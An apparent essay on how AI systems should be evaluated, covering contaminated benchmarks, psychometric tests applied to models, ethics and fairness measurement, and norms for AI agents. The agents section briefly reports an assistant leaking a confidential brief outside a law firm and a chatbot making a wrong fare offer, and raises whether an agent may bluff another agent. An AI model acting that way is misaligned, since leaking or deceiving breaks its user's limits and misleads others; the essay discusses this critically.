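Many developers give models tests that psychologists or teachers have already validated, which saves them from designing their own. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to this in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*. They compare it to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. The makers of a psychological test calibrate it on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and Sühr and colleagues argue that its scores may mean something else, or nothing, outside that population.

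Memorized text is one reason. Take an invented arithmetic question: a baker fills 7 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls, so how many are left? A ten-year-old who has never seen the question and answers 54 has probably multiplied and then subtracted. A language model may have done the same, or it may have read the question and its answer during training. Let *m* be the share of a test's questions whose answers the model has memorized, and *r* the share of the others it gets right. Its score is:

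*s = m + (1 − m)r*

| | Answers memorized | Right on the other questions | Score on the test | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model | 60% | 50% | 80% | 50% |

A pupil's score on an arithmetic test predicts how she will do on similar problems later, but the same score doesn't reliably predict how a model will do, because the model may have seen the test questions during training. Teachers seldom have to worry about this, since few pupils have seen the questions beforehand.

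Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics problems, probably because earlier models had trained on the originals. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics and object mainly to treating it as a test of general logical reasoning. They recommend that benchmark makers keep some questions secret and add a unique string of characters to the published ones to help detect whether a model has trained on them.

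None of this shows that models can't reason. A model that solves a previously unsolved problem can't have memorized the answer. Benchmarks can also underrate a model. Some require answers in a strict format, so a model that reasons correctly but misplaces a bracket may get no marks.

Personality tests raise a different problem. One common questionnaire asks people how far they agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Psychologists describe the answers with a formula like this:

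*x = α + λξ + ε*

Here *x* is the answer, *ξ* is the person's open-mindedness, *α* is a baseline and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. The loading, *λ*, is the strength of the link between trait and answer. In a sample of 470 people it was 0.60, so open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in their answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to GPT-4, a model from 2023, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for only about 6%.

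A woman who agrees that she is inventive may be remembering the time she fixed a tap with a bicycle part. A model has no such memories, but it can produce a plausible answer from its training text, which includes many people's descriptions of themselves and probably discussions of the questionnaire. The loadings are compatible with this explanation but don't prove it.

The comparison is also uneven. The human loading describes differences among 470 people, whereas 100 runs of one model are more like asking the same person 100 times. Her answers might vary with her mood or boredom, which would have little to do with how open-minded she is. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 questions because the model's answers to them never varied. They accept that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also report that other versions of the experiment, such as giving the model different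 personas, didn't make the questionnaire work as it does for people.

A better reason for caution is that a model can get human-like scores by accident. Personality questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything. Scoring turns the second 4 into a 2, so the average is 3. Human averages are also close to 3 (between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample), so the model can appear to have an ordinary personality.

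These examples lack *measurement invariance*, which a test has if people with the same amount of a trait are equally likely to give each answer, whatever group they belong to. Differential item functioning, which test makers have looked for since the debates over the SAT, is a failure of this requirement in a single question. So the main argument for giving AI its own tests comes from the people who make tests for humans.

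Professional exams can fail in a simpler way, by leaving out things their makers could take for granted in human candidates. An exam for lawyers doesn't need to check whether candidates invent court cases, because people who know enough law to pass hardly ever do. Language models have passed the bar exam, and American lawyers have filed documents citing cases that AI made up. Sühr and colleagues suggest that exam results encourage misplaced trust, although nobody has shown that those lawyers relied on the results.

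### Inheriting the method without the test

The disagreement between Wallach's team and Sühr's is smaller than their papers' titles suggest. Wallach and colleagues want developers to adopt the way social scientists build and check measures, but they say explicitly that they don't want tests designed for people transferred to AI systems without rethinking. Sühr and colleagues want new tests, but they would validate them with methods from psychology, and they recommend the 2014 testing *Standards* as a possible model. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) had already made the same distinction between psychologists' tests and their methods. It warned that programmers could solve the puzzles in a human intelligence test themselves and build the solutions into a program, as one programmer did in the 1960s. It recommended learning from psychologists how to design new tests.

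Developers can therefore inherit the testers' duty to validate a test without reusing their questions. This version of the inheritance view is stronger than one that would require giving every model an IQ test. It is easy to defend because using a test on a new population without first validating it there would break the testers' own rules.

The inherited methods still leave some questions open. Test makers calibrate a test on a sample from a population, but nobody has settled what the population of language models is, or whether to treat a model as one individual or as a crowd. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and new models keep replacing old ones. A benchmark also may not measure the same thing in two models. MMLU, a popular collection of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90%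 in law and 50% in chemistry will score 84% on the two subjects together, while a model that gets 80% in law and 90% in chemistry will score only 81%.

AI researchers also have advantages that psychologists lack. They can ask a model the same question a thousand times with small changes in wording, without earlier attempts affecting later answers. They can sometimes control exactly what text a model is trained on, which helps them test whether it is reasoning or repeating something from its training. Psychologists can't make a child forget a lesson and then test her again to see whether she had reasoned or remembered.

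### Measuring whether a model is ethical

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is, however carefully anyone validates it. They circulated a draft of their paper, *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, in 2022.

A benchmark needs correct answers, and researchers have often tried to get them from moral dilemmas. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one. In another version, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would act in both cases. A follower of Kant would refuse to push the man, because that uses him merely as a means. Most people say they would pull the switch but not push. Philosophers use such cases to show where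 moral theories disagree, so researchers who mark one answer as correct take a side without arguing for it.

LaCroix and Luccioni also object that scoring answers this way assumes there are objective moral facts, which AI researchers are seldom in a position to establish. They add that even if those facts existed, real situations vary too much for such a benchmark to work. They would rather talk about a system's values, because this forces people to say which values they mean and whose they are.

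The best reply, though nobody wrote it as one, comes from research on measuring bias and fairness. Researchers can state their moral assumptions first and then measure how far a system departs from them. Bommasani and Liang (2024), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, define bias as the distance between the associations in a text and a reference that the user has to choose. Suppose a model writes 100 passages about scientists, and 70 of the scientists are men and 30 are women. If the reference is equal numbers, the bias is:

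*|0.70 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.40*

If the reference is a workforce in which 65% of scientists are men, the same passages have a bias of only 0.10. The calculation can't determine which reference is right, but readers can see from the result that someone chose one.

Bommasani and Liang checked their measures against eight criteria, closely following Jacobs and Wallach. Their measure for word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, strongly matched trends in American employment. Some older measures were unrelated to those trends or even ran in the opposite direction. Jacobs and Wallach had supported their proposal mostly with already known scandals, so these results are useful evidence that their checks can also find faults in measures researchers still use.

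Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, propose a similar approach for models that produce text or images. The evaluator has to state what counts as a benefit or harm and which differences between people may justify unequal treatment. People who are alike in the relevant respects should then have the same chances of benefit. Suppose two groups of users with the same subscription ask a chatbot how to appeal against a parking fine, one in standard English and the other in a regional dialect. If the first group gets a complete answer 90% of the time and the second 70%, the chatbot is unfair by any standard that treats dialect as irrelevant. Truong and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't resolve disagreements about what is relevant.

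LaCroix and Luccioni are right that no single score could show that a system is ethical. But the reply meets their demand, since it requires people to say whose values they are measuring. Poverty researchers, too, can measure either spending or possessions as long as they say which. LaCroix and Luccioni also acknowledge that moral theories often imply the same action. Under almost any theory, it is wrong for a model to help someone cheat a widow out of her savings. A benchmark of such cases could show that a model has failed badly, though passing it would not show that the model is ethical.

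### A model with no field of its own

The norms in the earlier cases belonged to a field such as poverty measurement or hiring, but a general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one field. The same person may ask it to explain a blood test, draft a will and write a birthday poem. The inheritance view therefore seems to give its developers no way to identify which field's norms they have inherited. This objection is more serious than the earlier ones because it challenges the idea that there is always an established practice to inherit from.

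Mussgnug compares models with people to defend his reply that developers must respect the norms of every field in which people use the model. Someone may work in a bank, go to church, visit friends and take part in politics, but she must still follow the rules of each setting and adapt as she moves between them. He makes the comparison only for the sake of argument, since he distrusts talk of models approaching human intelligence. In practice, he says, developers can build models that adapt to their setting, train separate versions for different fields, or prohibit some uses.

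This is a good answer to a company that uses its model's generality as an excuse. If it lets the model explain blood tests, it can't complain that medical standards are a burden. But the comparison leaves out how people recognise their setting. A doctor at work has a consulting room, a patient's file and a licence she could lose. At a dinner party she answers the same question more casually, and everyone understands why. A chatbot may see only "My father keeps forgetting his tablets. What should I do?" The message could come from a nurse, a worried son or a lawyer who wants to know whether an old man can still sign a contract.

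Wallach and colleagues insist that evidence of validity in one setting may not hold in another, so nobody can validate a general-purpose model once and for all. If a hospital installs the model to sort patients' messages, the hospital and the developer can test it for that purpose, and the inheritance view works as it would for any other medical software. When the worried son opens a chatbot, no institution has chosen that use, and perhaps nobody has tested it. Developers could find out what people commonly ask and test those uses by the standards of the relevant fields. Those standards already exist, but no profession has a rule for deciding which of the many uses to test first.

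### Agents

AI agents make the objection harder to answer because they act as well as talk. In August 2025, Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and Evans, who all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, published *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* in *Nature*. They call for better tests, stronger safeguards and rules for a world with millions of agents.

Most of the harms Gabriel and colleagues describe involve breaking existing norms. In one example, a lawyer asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for comments, and the assistant sends it to people outside the firm's team. Lawyers already have strict rules about confidentiality. In another, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare in November 2022, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the offer. The tribunal did not need a new ethics to decide who was responsible. Gabriel and colleagues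 also suggest, as a starting point, that an agent should do nothing that would be illegal for its user, which would have AI inherit existing law directly.

Their proposals for testing also combine old and new. They want developers to rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on realistic trials, including deliberate attacks and long-term randomized studies of how agents affect people. For the lawyer's assistant, a developer could set up a simulated office, give the agent 100 briefs and an address list of colleagues and outsiders, and count how many briefs leak. Nobody needed quite this kind of test for human clerks, but the developer would still use the lawyers' rule to decide what counts as a leak.

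Gabriel and colleagues make a better case for new norms when they discuss companionship. After the company behind the Replika chatbot changed its software in 2023, many users felt that the change had damaged their chatbot partners' personalities, and one compared it to a lobotomy. A therapist who retires can help patients find someone else, but no established practice covers a firm that can alter or discontinue thousands of people's closest companion overnight. Gabriel and colleagues want such firms to be open about how long a product will last, let users take their data elsewhere and accept a duty of care.

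When they wrote, some of their examples were still predictions, such as an agent that could find a better phone contract, switch to it and cancel the old one. An opinion article in Undark (March 2026) described agents that already make phone calls, file work orders, publish content, create cryptocurrency wallets and work across different applications. A system called OpenClaw gives agents a lasting memory and broad permissions, and many people who run it don't understand the risks. The article argues that those responsible for law and ethics are "behind the curve" and need new language and forms of governance.

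Mussgnug's argument is now partly out of date. In January 2025 he could say that the vast majority of AI work concerned systems built for particular tasks, and he set aside autonomous general intelligence. The agents of late 2026 fit neither description well. They work in many fields with little supervision, but much of what they do is familiar. An agent that files a work order is subject to the rules of that workplace, and one that phones people to sell them something is subject to the rules on selling. His reply still works for single actions like these.

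Relying on a profession's norms works less well when nobody involved knows them. A profession relies on its members' training, but someone who runs an agent at home may give it access to their email, bank account and medical records without having learned any field's norms. The developer then has to build in the restraint that a trained person would have shown. Gabriel and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide how often an agent should stop and ask. A developer may have to choose one setting for millions of users, some of whom will find it maddening and others dangerously lax.

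The call for new norms is most convincing where agents deal with one another. Undark mentions Moltbook, a chatroom only for AI agents. Gabriel and colleagues want technical standards for interactions between agents, certification before release, shared reports of failures and perhaps agents that monitor other agents. Suppose a customer's agent and a phone company's agent agree on a two-year contract in less than a second. Existing law may well determine who has to pay, but it gives less guidance on whether the customer's agent may bluff, what it must disclose to the other agent, or what records both should keep so that people can later find out what happened.
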